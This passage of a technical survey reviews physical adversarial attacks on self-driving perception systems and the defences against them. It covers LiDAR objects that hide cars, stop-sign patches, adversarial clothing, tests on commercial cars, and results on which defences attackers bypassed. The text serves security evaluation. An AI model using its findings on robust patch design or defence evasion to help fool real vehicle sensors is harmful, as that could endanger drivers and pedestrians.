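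Their simulation also leaves out differences in material, which are one form of manufacturing error. A LiDAR records how strongly each pulse returns as well as how far it travelled, and the strength depends on the material. Cheng and colleagues set the strength to zero everywhere to study shape on its own. Two copies of an object, one in pale cardboard and one in dark plastic, would therefore produce identical readings in their tests but different ones from a real sensor.

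The omission could matter, because in *OBJVanish*'s simulations of one scene, changing only the strength of the returns from a pedestrian lowered the six detectors' success in finding the person by about 7 to 16 percentage points. An attacker who reproduces the computed shape exactly in a different material may get a stronger or weaker attack than in simulation.

### Frames, drives and placements

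For the main physical trials, the table lists the number of frames and the number of separate times the researchers appear to have placed the attack.

| Trial | Separate placements | Frames |
|---|---|---|
| Printed object, *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* | 1 | 36 |
| Printed cube, Cao and colleagues | 1 | 108 |
| Miniature cone, Cao and colleagues | 20 | one result per position |
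| Two drones, Zhu and colleagues | 2 places | 801 |
| Cardboard around a parked car, Zhu and colleagues | 2 | 70 and 69 |
| Cardboard on a car, *AE-Morpher* | 2 | not reported |

Successive frames resemble one another because the object, the street and most of the viewing angle stay the same. If each drive produces m frames and the correlation between the results of any two of them is ρ, n frames carry about as much information as

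n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the drone trial, a drive of 25 m at 2 m per second lasts 12.5 seconds. At ten scans per second, that is about 125 frames, so the 801 frames probably came from six drives, one from each direction in each place.

The 801 frames are equivalent to about 56 independent frames if ρ is 0.1, and to 12 if ρ is 0.5. Zhu and colleagues report an overall success rate of 88.5%. The standard error of that rate is about 1 percentage point if every frame is treated as independent, but 4 points with 56 independent frames and 9 with 12. None of the studies reports ρ, although anyone with the per-frame results from several comparable drives could estimate it.

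Recording more frames does not make up for testing too few placements. If an object works in the one position tested, the 95% confidence interval for the share of positions in which it would work runs from about 5% to 100%, however many frames are recorded. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one placement in ten fails, an experimenter would need 29 placements in a row without a failure. The miniature trial comes closest, with 20 placements, but two of them failed.

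Manufacturing error has been studied even less. Each printed trial used one copy of its object, and none of these studies reports measuring a finished object and comparing it with its design. The cardboard objects in *AE-Morpher* cost less than $15 each, so several copies would have been affordable. Testing several copies in the same position would show how much the results vary between copies, and measuring each one would show whether failures came from errors in its shape.

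## Testing installed patches across viewpoints and on working systems

An attacker prints and places a patch once, so its printing and placement errors stay fixed while cameras record it from distances and angles that change from frame to frame. A patch may tolerate either the errors or the changes in view alone and still fail when both are present.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector's confidence in a stop sign is 0.20 in the photograph used to compute the patch, and its detection threshold is 0.50. Dull ink raises the confidence by 0.12, a crooked placement by 0.10 and a more distant view by 0.15. With any two of these, the detector still misses the sign, but all three raise the confidence to 0.57 and the detector finds it. This example adds the effects together, but real effects may not combine that way.

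### The stop-sign dispute

The first dispute over whether attacks survive a change in viewpoint concerned stop signs. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. At 0.5 m, the detector YOLO found 65% of the unaltered prints but 29% of those altered by the most effective of three methods. At 1.5 m it found 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect.

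One attack, by contrast, had a larger effect at the greater distance. Its patterns, computed against a classifier, lowered YOLO's detection rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 m and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 m. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the attack's coarser patterns, which would be less degraded by distance, but the test used only 30 signs.

They also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with YOLO running. The detector rarely misread an altered sign, and its clearest error was reporting a "sports ball" in two frames. Their evidence on angle is more limited because it comes from one poster that fooled YOLO from one direction at about 20 cm. None of the three methods optimised the pattern for more than one view, so the trials show how poorly single-view patterns work from other views but don't test patterns optimised for several.

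Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, computed black and white stickers using real photographs of a stop sign from many distances and angles, along with simulated changes. A classifier labeled the stickered sign as a 45 mph speed limit at all 15 tested combinations of distance (1.5 to 12 m) and angle (up to 60 degrees). In frames sampled from a car that started about 75 m away and drove at up to 20 mph, the classifier gave that label 84.8% of the time.

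Some of the 15 successes were narrow. At 1.5 m and 45 degrees, the classifier gave the speed limit a probability of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31, so a small further error in printing or placement might have reversed the result. The margin was wider at about 4.5 m, straight on, where the probabilities were 0.79 and 0.05.

The researchers also cropped the classifier's pictures to the sign by hand. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same pictures and videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. They argued that cropping a sign to its edges and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find its own box and seldom gets it exactly right, so even a perfectly placed sticker reaches the labelling step shifted and rescaled,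 as if it had been misplaced on the sign.

Eykholt and colleagues measured part of this effect by cropping the pictures at random while keeping most of the sign in view. The two classifiers then output the chosen wrong label in about 70% and 60% of cases, compared with 100% and 80% for careful crops. With random crops, they still output a wrong label of some kind in 90% and 100% of cases.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues then attacked the YOLO v2 detector in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). Early versions of the pattern failed as soon as the sign moved from its original position in the image, so the team placed and rotated the sign at random during optimisation. They minimised the highest stop-sign probability across YOLO v2's candidate boxes. They filmed a full-sized poster and a pair of stickers while approaching from about 9 m. The table shows the share of frames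 in which the detector missed the sign.

| Detector and setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

The patterns were computed only for YOLO v2, so the Faster R-CNN results reflect both the change of model and the physical errors. The stickers did especially badly when part of the sign was outside the picture, because one of the two stickers could then be out of view. The rates include frames in which the detectors would have missed an ordinary sign. The researchers aligned the stickers carefully, so the trial does not test careless placement.

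Lu, Sibai and Fabry had been sceptical of such attacks, but their *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) presented physical signs that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, although the changes to the signs had to be large. The failures of July 2017 therefore came mainly from how the patterns were computed, not from detectors being immune.

### From sampled views to an operational envelope

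Testing a patch from fifteen viewpoints or on one drive leaves most views untested. Collections of photographs add variety but don't give researchers more control over the test conditions. Yuan and Zhang describe APRICOT, released in 2020, as more than 1,000 labelled photographs of printed patches in natural scenes. Every photograph includes real printing, placement and capture errors, but each records a single view. REAP, from 2023, uses software to insert patches into real driving photographs, matching each sign's angle and lighting. This allows far more trials but leaves out the errors introduced by printing a patch and sticking it on by hand.

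AdvScene, which Yuan and Zhang published in May 2026, instead rebuilds a real scene in software and moves the camera through it. Its aim is to measure the operational envelope,

E = {θ ∈ Θ : S(θ) = 1}.

Here θ is one viewing condition, Θ is the set of conditions under study, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack works under θ and 0 if it fails. A condition consists of the camera's orientation, its direction and distance from the object, and its zoom and image offset.

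The envelope, E, corresponds to the set A in the mathematical analysis. A covers changes to the patch's position, shape and colours in a fixed scene, while E covers changes in the view of a fixed patch. Each depends on the other. A patch placed 2 cm too low has a different envelope from one placed correctly, and it works throughout a car's pass only if the car's whole path lies inside that envelope.

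AdvScene uses 3D Gaussian splatting to build a model of a clean scene from photographs taken from many sides. The model consists of soft-edged coloured blobs, each with its own position, size and opacity, and a computer can draw it from viewpoints that were not photographed. An existing attack method then computes a patch for one photograph, the anchor view.

The difficult step is putting the patch into the 3D model from a single picture. Many arrangements of blobs would look right from the anchor view but wrong from others, for instance if the patch floated in front of the sign. AdvScene recolours the blobs already on the object's surface and adds new ones for the pattern's fine detail. An optimiser matches the result to the attacked photograph inside the patch and to the clean scene outside it, and checks the surroundings from other viewpoints. AdvScene also fits a plane to the visible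 surface and keeps the new blobs close to it.

Yuan and Zhang switched off these parts one at a time. When they did not optimise the new blobs, the average error in the patch's colours rose from 0.127 to 0.333, so the original blobs were too coarse to reproduce the pattern. Removing the attachment to the surface made the anchor view match slightly better but increased the depth error in other views.

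### The check against printed patches

Yuan and Zhang tested the method on seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They printed each patch, attached it and photographed it from many positions, taking about 305 images per scene. For each photograph, they estimated the camera's position and rendered the same view in AdvScene. They also tried the usual shortcut, which warps the flat patch to fit the view and pastes it onto a picture of the clean scene. The table shows how often each version made an image classifier give the chosen wrong label.

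| Distance | Angle from straight on | Printed patch | Flat warping | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
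| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All views | All angles | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

AdvScene's headline agreement is 99.30%, compared with 93.54% for flat warping. Agreement means 100% minus the gap between two average success rates, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Averaging the gaps in the eight rows instead gives 6.3 percentage points for AdvScene and 19.0 for flat warping. By this measure, AdvScene has a larger advantage over flat warping than the headline figures suggest, but its own match is less close.

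Flat warping was least accurate in close, oblique views, where it made the pattern face the camera too directly and predicted 60% success for a patch that almost never worked. Beyond 3 m, its estimates were closer than AdvScene's to the results from photographs, though they were too low and AdvScene's were too high.

Matching averages also do not show that the same pictures succeeded. Two unrelated sets of results with success rates of 45% and 46% would agree on about half of all pairs by chance. Yuan and Zhang do not report how often individual pairs agreed, which would be the stricter test.

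The comparison gives indirect evidence of how the errors combine. AdvScene renders the computed patch in its computed position, so its images contain no printing or placement error. Within 3 m, the printed patches did about as well as the rendered ones, which suggests that those errors had little effect on these seven objects. Beyond 3 m, the printed patches did much worse. Yuan and Zhang attribute this to small errors in the reconstruction and the estimated camera positions, which matter more when the object fills fewer pixels. Dulled colours combined with low resolution could produce the same gap, and scanning the prints and rendering the scans would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

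At angles over 45 degrees, the printed patches worked in 0.2% of photographs taken from under 1 m but 66.9% of those taken from 1 to 3 m, which is puzzling. The number of photographs in each group is not reported, so different objects may dominate the two groups. The seven patches were apparently attached only once each, so the results cover many views but few separate installations.

### Where installed patches work

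Yuan and Zhang ran AdvScene on 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs. They varied nine viewing conditions and used 2,457 pictures per scene. For attacks meant to cause any error, they subtracted the failures that happened without a patch.

Attacks that needed one particular wrong label worked near the anchor view, but their success dropped sharply as the camera moved away. Attacks that only had to hide an object or produce any wrong label worked over a wider range of views, though they also weakened with larger changes. Among the LiDAR attacks, too, those that hid a car tolerated more displacement than those that pushed its box in a chosen direction. Rolling the camera about its line of sight had little effect, because it barely changes the patch's visible area.

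In the driving scenes, the envelope of viewpoints where a patch worked was lopsided. A car's camera views a roadside sign from one side, so the view becomes more oblique when the camera moves one way but not the other. The envelopes also differed between two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, for the same views. Larger patches worked more often but failed at the same distances and angles as smaller ones, and round and square patches had similar envelopes.

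The width of the envelope depended most on EOT. Patches computed without it had almost no success away from the anchor view. Optimising with rotations of up to 5 degrees and shifts of 3 pixels helped slightly, while rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of 12 pixels and larger changes of scale widened the envelope considerably. Raising the limits to 30 degrees and 18 pixels brought no consistent gain. Nearly all the benefit came from the geometric changes. Patches optimised only for blur, noise and compression, or only for camera resolution, mostly failed.

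NPS and TV made much less difference. TV helped slightly near the favourable distances, and NPS changed almost nothing. But the patches were rendered, not printed, so this test could not have shown the main benefit NPS is supposed to bring. It does show that restricting the patch to printable colours weakened the attack little.

Moving a patch to a different object of the same kind, such as from one book to another in a different scene, reduced its success rate almost to the level without a patch. The attack tested had to produce a particular wrong label, so attacks that hide an object might transfer better.

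These large tests have much weaker physical support than the first seven scenes. The photographs covered a single classifier and one kind of attack, mostly at short range, while the driving tests concern detectors and signs that are normally viewed from well beyond 3 m. AdvScene also keeps every patch exactly where the attacker computed it. Shifting each patch a few centimetres in the model and repeating the sweep would show how placement error changes the envelope. Apparently, no published test has measured this.

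### Patches on and around a car

Aerial trials show that an attack can perform best in edited images but do worse once installed. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* compares a patch on a car's roof with strips laid on the ground around it. The detector, YOLOv3, gives each box an objectness score for how likely it is to contain any object. In edited images, three strips around the car lowered this score by an average of 85.51%, the roof patch by 72.59%, and strips on only two sides by 67.43%.

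The printed results in the 2026 study come from an earlier trial by Du, Chen and colleagues, reported in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). They filmed cars from the tenth floor of a building, 40 m up, and from a drone at 60 m. When the cars were parked in sunlight on the street below the building, the roof patch reduced a grey car's objectness score to 25% of its usual value and a white car's to 29%. The strips reduced the scores to 43% and 75%.

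In Du and colleagues' digital tests, the roof patch reduced scores to about 29% of their original level, and the strips reduced them to about 19%. The roof patch therefore lost almost none of its effect when moved from digital to physical tests, while the strips lost much of theirs. This comparison is approximate because the two measures average the scores differently.

The likely reason is alignment. A roof patch stays in the same place on the car, but the strips' effect depends on their position relative to the car and the road. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* lists small placement errors, changes of viewpoint and partly hidden strips among the probable causes, but does not measure any of them. The design of the original attack supports the alignment explanation, since Du and colleagues varied the patches' size and rotation during optimisation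 but list no sideways shifts. The strips were 20 cm wide, so a driver who parked 30 cm off centre would misplace the car by more than a strip's width. Such narrow strips may also lose more detail than a roof patch when seen from 40 m.

The evidence for the reversal is thin because Du and colleagues tested the printed strips in only two settings. In the car park, a roof patch left the white car with 75% of its objectness, the same share that the strips left in the street, so the location mattered as much as the type of patch.

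The digital ranking also depends on the measure. The roof patch reduced the detector's average precision from 56.2% to 6.0%, and the strips reduced it to 7.5%, so by this measure the roof patch was already slightly more effective before printing. The study's finding that simulating weather during optimisation produces worse patches also depends on the measure. Adding weather reduced the roof patch's effect on objectness from 72.6% to 53.8%, but lowered average precision further, to 4.1%.

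TV mattered more from the air than in AdvScene. Strips computed without it lowered objectness by 33%, compared with 81% at a moderate TV weight and 47% at a very high one. A camera 40 m up records the strips in few pixels, which probably makes fine detail useless, and too much smoothing leaves almost no pattern.

All these results come from YOLOv3, a detector from 2018. It was chosen partly because the attack is designed to reduce its objectness score. Many newer detectors, including YOLOv8, have no separate objectness score, so the attack would need a different loss, which might change whether patches work better on the roof or on the ground.

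### Commercial traffic-sign systems

A car's software combines information from multiple frames, and often multiple sensors, before it warns the driver or brakes. Early tests on complete systems usually involved one vehicle. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* describes an experiment in which markings on the road made Tesla's Autopilot follow a false lane towards oncoming traffic, and another with a translucent patch on a Tesla Model X. Such tests show that an attack can affect a complete system, but not how many systems it affects.

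Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four commercial car models from leading US brands. They computed patches against publicly available models, because the cars' software is closed, and tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and car, 28 had no effect. The other two worked every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The papers that introduced these attacks had reported an average of 51.6% when transferring them between research models.

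Poor reproduction of the attacks probably does not explain their failures on the road. On the research models, Wang and colleagues' versions of three attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers. The failures could instead come from differences between the public and commercial models, from physical errors, or from the way the cars combine frames. The trials cannot separate these causes, but they did reveal an important feature of how the cars combine frames.

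The tested systems stored the type and position of each sign they detected until the car passed it, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. Ordinary object tracking also carries a detection across missed frames, but typically for less than 3 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 42 m in that time. If the car detects a sign 80 m away and the patch then takes effect, a tracker would drop the sign before the car reached it, but a system with spatial memorization would still have it stored.

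### What counts as success over a whole drive

With spatial memory, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the system could detect the sign. A single detection defeats it. An attack that makes the system see a sign that isn't there has the opposite advantage, since it needs to work only once. If there are n such moments and the attack works at each with an independent probability p, the chances over a whole approach are

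pⁿ for hiding a sign, and 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for creating one.

If a hiding attack works 95% of the time at each of 20 moments, it would work at all 20 on 36% of approaches. A false sign that appears 10% of the time would appear at least once on 88%. These figures exaggerate the contrast because real frames are not independent. Still, Wang and colleagues found a similar effect when they re-evaluated published attacks. Some hiding attacks with success rates of roughly 50% to 90% by earlier measures fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model. One design choice that had seemed to raise the success rate by more than 20 percentage points raised it by about one.

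The same video can therefore count as a success or a failure for the attack. In the outdoor poster test, YOLO v2 missed the stop sign in 156 of 215 frames. Eykholt and colleagues expected a real system to follow the majority of its predictions, and under that rule the attack would probably succeed. A system with spatial memory would have detected the sign in one of the other 59 frames and remembered it. Lu and colleagues also assumed majority voting, but expected it to protect the car because their patterns rarely worked in more than a few frames.

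When a system tracks objects across frames, a hiding attack has to make the detector miss the object in enough consecutive frames for the tracker to drop it, so the order of the failures matters as well as their number. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking makes attacks on self-driving cars harder, but carefully designed ones could still succeed.

How failures are spread over installations also matters when a system remembers signs across frames. Patches that hide a sign in 90% of frames on every drive would almost always fail against a system with spatial memory, while patches that hide it in every frame on nine drives in ten would succeed on those nine. Most of the camera trials report only the share of frames in which the sign was hidden, which is about the same in both cases. Researchers could distinguish them by repeating the drive with freshly printed and separately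 placed patches and counting the drives on which the system never registered the sign.

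## Trials of defences

Errors in making and placing an attack protect a system mainly against attackers who did not allow for them. A 15 cm shift nearly halved the success rate of the rooftop mesh, whose optimiser had never sampled a misplaced object. The patches that Yuan and Zhang tested mostly failed away from the anchor view unless the attacker had used EOT.

The same is true of clothing. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) printed computed patterns on shirts and trousers, which sit differently on different people. During optimisation, they cropped each pattern at random from a slightly larger one, shifting it by up to 5% of its width in either direction. In simulation, patterns optimised without these shifts lost the most effectiveness when displaced, and larger shifts during optimisation made patterns more tolerant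 of displacement.

Sensor noise may help the attacker. When Cheng and colleagues added noise to simulated scans, PointPillars' average precision fell in all 16 combinations of driving scenario and rooftop object. With nothing on the roof, precision fell in only one of the four scenarios, by 0.01. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) criticises defences that handle natural noise and adversarial patches separately, and the results from Cheng and colleagues are a good reason to test noise and attacks together.

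### Retraining LiDAR detectors

A defender can also retrain the detector so that fewer positions or shapes fool it. Zhu and colleagues tried this on PIXOR, using their finding that most adversarial locations lie around a car's edge. For every car in the training data, they chose ten random locations along the edge and trained the detector to stay confident when points appeared there. The new training loss was

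L_pred − β Σ L′(X),

where L_pred is the detector's usual loss, the sum runs over the cars, X is the set of ten locations, and β was 0.01. L′ stands in for the highest confidence among the boxes near the car. The original measure counts a box fully or not at all, depending on its overlap with the car, so training can't follow its gradient. L′ instead reduces a box's weight steadily as it moves away from the true position.

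Zhu and colleagues then reran AdvLo on the retrained detector, so the attacker could adapt. The success rate was 34%, and it rose to 59% when they increased Q, the number of locations in each random set, to 60.

Zhu and colleagues do not state which Q produced the 34%. Without the defence, AdvLo hid 77% of cars at Q = 20, 82% at Q = 30 and 93% at Q = 50, so the defence lowered the rate by between 43 and 59 percentage points. With the defence, the rate at Q = 60 was still about 34 points below the undefended 93% at Q = 50, the closest comparison available because there is no undefended result at Q = 60. The wider search may also have needed more objects, as wider searches did on the original detector, but the paper gives no figures for the retrained one.

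It is also uncertain how the defence affects the detector's accuracy when there is no attack. The paper reports that using more than ten locations per car may reduce it, but gives no accuracy figures, even for the version tested.

Their other, simpler defence was to insert ten random clusters of points around one car in each training scan and retrain PIXOR in the usual way. AdvLo still hid 75% of cars, a reduction of 2 to 18 points, depending on Q. The edge method worked much better, but it also changed the loss, protected every car in the scan and concentrated on the edges, so the trial can't show which of these differences mattered most.

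Tu and colleagues had much more success with random objects. They scattered 50 to 200 points in space, joined them into a solid made of tetrahedra, and removed some of the outer pieces at random. During training, they put one such object on the roof of one car in each scan. They also tried adversarial training, in which the detector learns from attacks computed as it trains. They updated the mesh and the detector alternately, and replaced the mesh with a new random one every 30 steps. The table shows the share of cars hidden from PIXOR and, in the last row, its average precision without an attack.

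| Object on the roof | Original detector | Random objects | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form mesh | 77.3% | 14.4% | 10.8% |
| Altered couch | 68.6% | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| Altered canoe | 59.5% | 19.6% | 18.7% |
| Altered cabinet | 54.1% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| No attack (average precision) | 74.4% | 74.9% | 74.0% |

For the free-form mesh, Tu and colleagues optimised a new shape against each retrained detector, so these results account for an attacker who adapts to the defence. It is unclear whether they did the same for the household objects. All the tests were simulated, and a better search might find stronger shapes.

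Training on random objects gave most of the benefit with no apparent loss of accuracy. PIXOR's weakness therefore seems to have come largely from the scarcity of loaded roofs in its training data, and much less from any particular shape. Random clusters helped much less in Zhu and colleagues' trial, even though it retrained the same kind of detector. This is probably because Tu and colleagues' attacker had to put one object roughly where the training objects had been, while AdvLo could use several objects and search a much larger space. AdvLo, which tolerated misplacement better, was thus also harder to remove by training on random examples, as one would expect if it had wider regions to draw on.

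Neither study measured those regions after retraining. A lower success rate could mean that each region had shrunk, that some had disappeared, or that the attack now needed more objects at once. Repeating the 5 to 40 cm shifts on the retrained detector would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Filters and random transformations

Some defences leave the detector unchanged and alter its input, in the hope of erasing the attack. One method rounds every value to a small number of levels. For a value x between 0 and 1 and a depth of b bits, the result is

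round(x(2ᵇ − 1)) / (2ᵇ − 1).

Rounding to b = 3 bits leaves eight levels, about 0.14 apart. This removes many changes of 0.02, but a printed patch with contrasts of 0.5 remains clearly visible.

Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. A 5-by-5-pixel filter erases an isolated bright stripe 2 pixels wide but leaves one 3 pixels wide unchanged. Blurring and added noise also damage mainly fine detail. Attackers already have to avoid fine detail because printing and distance degrade it, so a mild filter may remove little that the attack depends on.

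Random transformations have a similar weakness. Suppose the defender applies a random change g, such as a small rotation or rescaling, before the detector runs. An attacker who knows this can minimise

E[L(g(t(x)))],

where x is the attacked scene, t is a random physical distortion and L is the detector's confidence. This is EOT with a longer list of distortions. If the attack already tolerates the rotations that the defender uses, it may need no changes at all. A wider range of transformations makes the attacker's task harder, but also makes ordinary objects harder to recognise. Rounding blocks the gradient as well, but an attacker can get round that by treating the rounding step as if it did nothing while calculating the gradient.

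The study that introduced an adversarial traffic cone to fool a camera and a LiDAR together also tested four input filters in simulation. It applied rounding and median smoothing to both sensors' data, and JPEG compression and an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds the image, to the camera's data alone. Median smoothing worked best, possibly because it can flatten the small changes to the cone's shape. It lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 66% without making an ordinary cone harder to detect. With stronger filtering, the success rate eventually rose again because the sensors began to miss ordinary cones too.

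The attacker did not adapt to any of these filters, so even the 66% figure probably overstates the protection. The same researchers also retrained a camera detector, YOLOv3, on data that included attacked images. This reduced the success rate of an attack using a bench to 69%, and the detector still found every ordinary bench. Adversarial training reduced the success rate only to 95%, possibly because the researchers allowed just two optimisation steps for each training attack. They could not retrain the LiDAR model because Baidu does not release its training data. They do not say whether they computed new adversarial benches against the retrained detectors, so these figures may also overstate the protection.

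### Defences against printed patches and clothes

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences. In edited images, hiding attacks reduced average precision for detecting people to 30.7% across 11 detectors. The best defence, NutNet, restored it to 76.5%, and two others, PAD and NAPGuard, came within a percentage point of that. The attackers had full access to the detectors but had not designed these patches against the defences.

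They then printed 30 patches and took 540 photographs at distances of 3, 6 and 9 m, at five light levels and from different angles. Defences that did well in digital tests generally did well on the photographs too. PAD was an exception because it often mistook people for patches and removed them. It also takes about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a moving car. All the defences did worst within 30 degrees of straight on, where average precision was 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. With only 18 photographs per patch, the trial could not cover every combination of conditions.

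Zheng and colleagues let the attacker adapt to the defence only in separate digital tests. SAC, which finds patches with a segmentation network, was easy to bypass. Local gradient smoothing (LGS), which suppresses areas with abrupt changes between pixels, was also easy to bypass, because an attacker can add a smoothness penalty much like the TV penalty that many attackers already use for printing. PAD held up well, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to a complex model that makes the attack hard to optimise. If so, the protection is limited, because working patches may still exist and a better search could find them.

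Zhang and colleagues physically tested attacks adapted to defences. They made four sets of clothes and filmed two people turning around in them. The table shows the share of frames in which Faster R-CNN missed the wearer, for three of the sets. The last set targeted three models at once: the undefended detector, the adversarially trained one, and one protected by feature norm clipping (FNC), which limits unusually strong signals inside the network.

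| Defence | Designed for the undefended detector | Designed for the adversarially trained detector | Designed for three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 76.6% | 64.8% |
| LGS | 28.1% | 78.9% | 82.8% |
| IDBD | 25.0% | 50.8% | 69.5% |
| Jedi | 78.9% | 83.6% | 87.5% |
| FNC | 95.3% | 46.9% | 98.4% |
| SAC | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |

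Adversarial training worked well at first, but the miss rate rose from 5.5% to 76.6% when the attacker adapted to it. LGS and IDBD, which filters areas with unusually irregular pixels, also stopped most of the attack from the first set of clothes. Those clothes had smooth patterns and were designed to allow for random distortions, so an attack built for the physical world doesn't necessarily get past a filter. But clothes designed to beat another defence got past LGS in most frames, although the attacker had not adapted them to LGS.

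Every reported result with SAC and NAPGuard was identical to the result with no defence, so they probably found no patch to remove. Both look for patches, but these patterns covered most of the body. In digital tests of ordinary patches, FNC kept average precision above 53% when the patch was the usual size, compared with 37% for the undefended detector, but an adapted patch 1.5 times as wide removed the benefit completely.

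Zheng and colleagues consider Jedi relatively robust to adaptive attacks because it targets the irregular pixels that patches generally contain. Jedi still failed in most frames against all the clothes, though none was designed to defeat it. The percentages are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 frames per result, with only two wearers and one copy of each design. The results are strong evidence that these defences can fail, but not a reliable basis for ranking defences that differ by a few percentage points.

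*PBCAT* describes a form of adversarial training against both patches and clothes. The method places a patch at random on an object, divides it into 64 squares and keeps the half where changes most affect the detector's loss. It then adds faint adversarial noise to the whole image. Against attacks adapted to each model, this training raised Faster R-CNN's average precision from 37.3% to 77.6% for a patch, and from below 1% to 60.2% and 56.4% for two clothing patterns. Precision on one set of clean images fell from 96.2% to 95.4%. Training on patches alone gave no improvement against the patch attack (35.4%) and almost none against clothes.

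Those results come from digital tests. The physical evidence is four videos of earlier adversarial clothes, in which the trained detector found the wearer in most frames. The clothes were not adapted to that detector, and the paper reports no success rate. The paper argues that digital tests are sufficient because printing errors and lighting differences only weaken an attack.

Zhang and colleagues found that physical conditions can also weaken a defence, which contradicts that argument. Against the clothes designed for three models, Jedi ranked first of nine defences in digital tests but fifth in physical ones, and FNC fell from third to last. Their attack also reduced a detector trained only on faint noise to 6.0% average precision in digital tests. A detector trained by the same method had scored 30.5% and 39.6% against the two clothing patterns in the *PBCAT* tests, so *PBCAT*'s own scores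 might also fall against the stronger clothes.

Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee against any patch, whatever its pattern or position, provided the number and size of patches stay within stated limits. One of them, ObjectSeeker, checks every possible patch location, and the computation it needs rises steeply with the number of patches. In Zheng and colleagues' test with one patch on YOLOv3, ObjectSeeker reached 69.2% average precision, compared with 87.4% for NutNet, which has no guarantee.

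### Physical consistency and second sensors

A system can also check whether a scan is physically possible. Points that appear to float in front of a fully visible background, for example, may come from a laser attack. This check does little against a drone or a piece of cardboard, which blocks beams like any other object.

A more promising check against hiding attacks would look for points that the detector has not assigned to any object. A hidden car still reflects the laser, so the software could treat any large cluster of points in the lane as an obstacle, even if the detector reports nothing there. The check needs a reliable way to separate objects from the road and to ignore spray and exhaust fumes. That method must also be independent of the attacked model, because a segmentation attack that relabels a car as ground would remove the points the check needs.

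Comparing a LiDAR with a camera requires accurate alignment in space and time, and a rule for disagreements. If the software accepts an object that either sensor detects, a hiding attack must defeat both sensors, but a false object needs to fool only one. If the software requires both sensors to agree, hiding an object takes defeating only one, while a false object must fool both. Two sensors that each miss 10% of objects independently would both miss only 1%, but an attack designed for both makes their failures coincide. In a driving simulator, neither the camera nor the LiDAR detected the adversarial traffic cone in any frame. A car running Baidu's Apollo hit that cone in all 100 runs but stopped for an ordinary cone every time.

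The cone's designers suggest adding radar, or more cameras and LiDARs at different positions, but did not test either. Zhu and colleagues also discuss extra sensors, and note that they add cost and that cameras and radar can be attacked too. Their drone attack targeted only a LiDAR detector. A camera might still have had a clear view of the car beneath the drones, so simply comparing the two sensors' outputs could have exposed the attack, but they did not test this.
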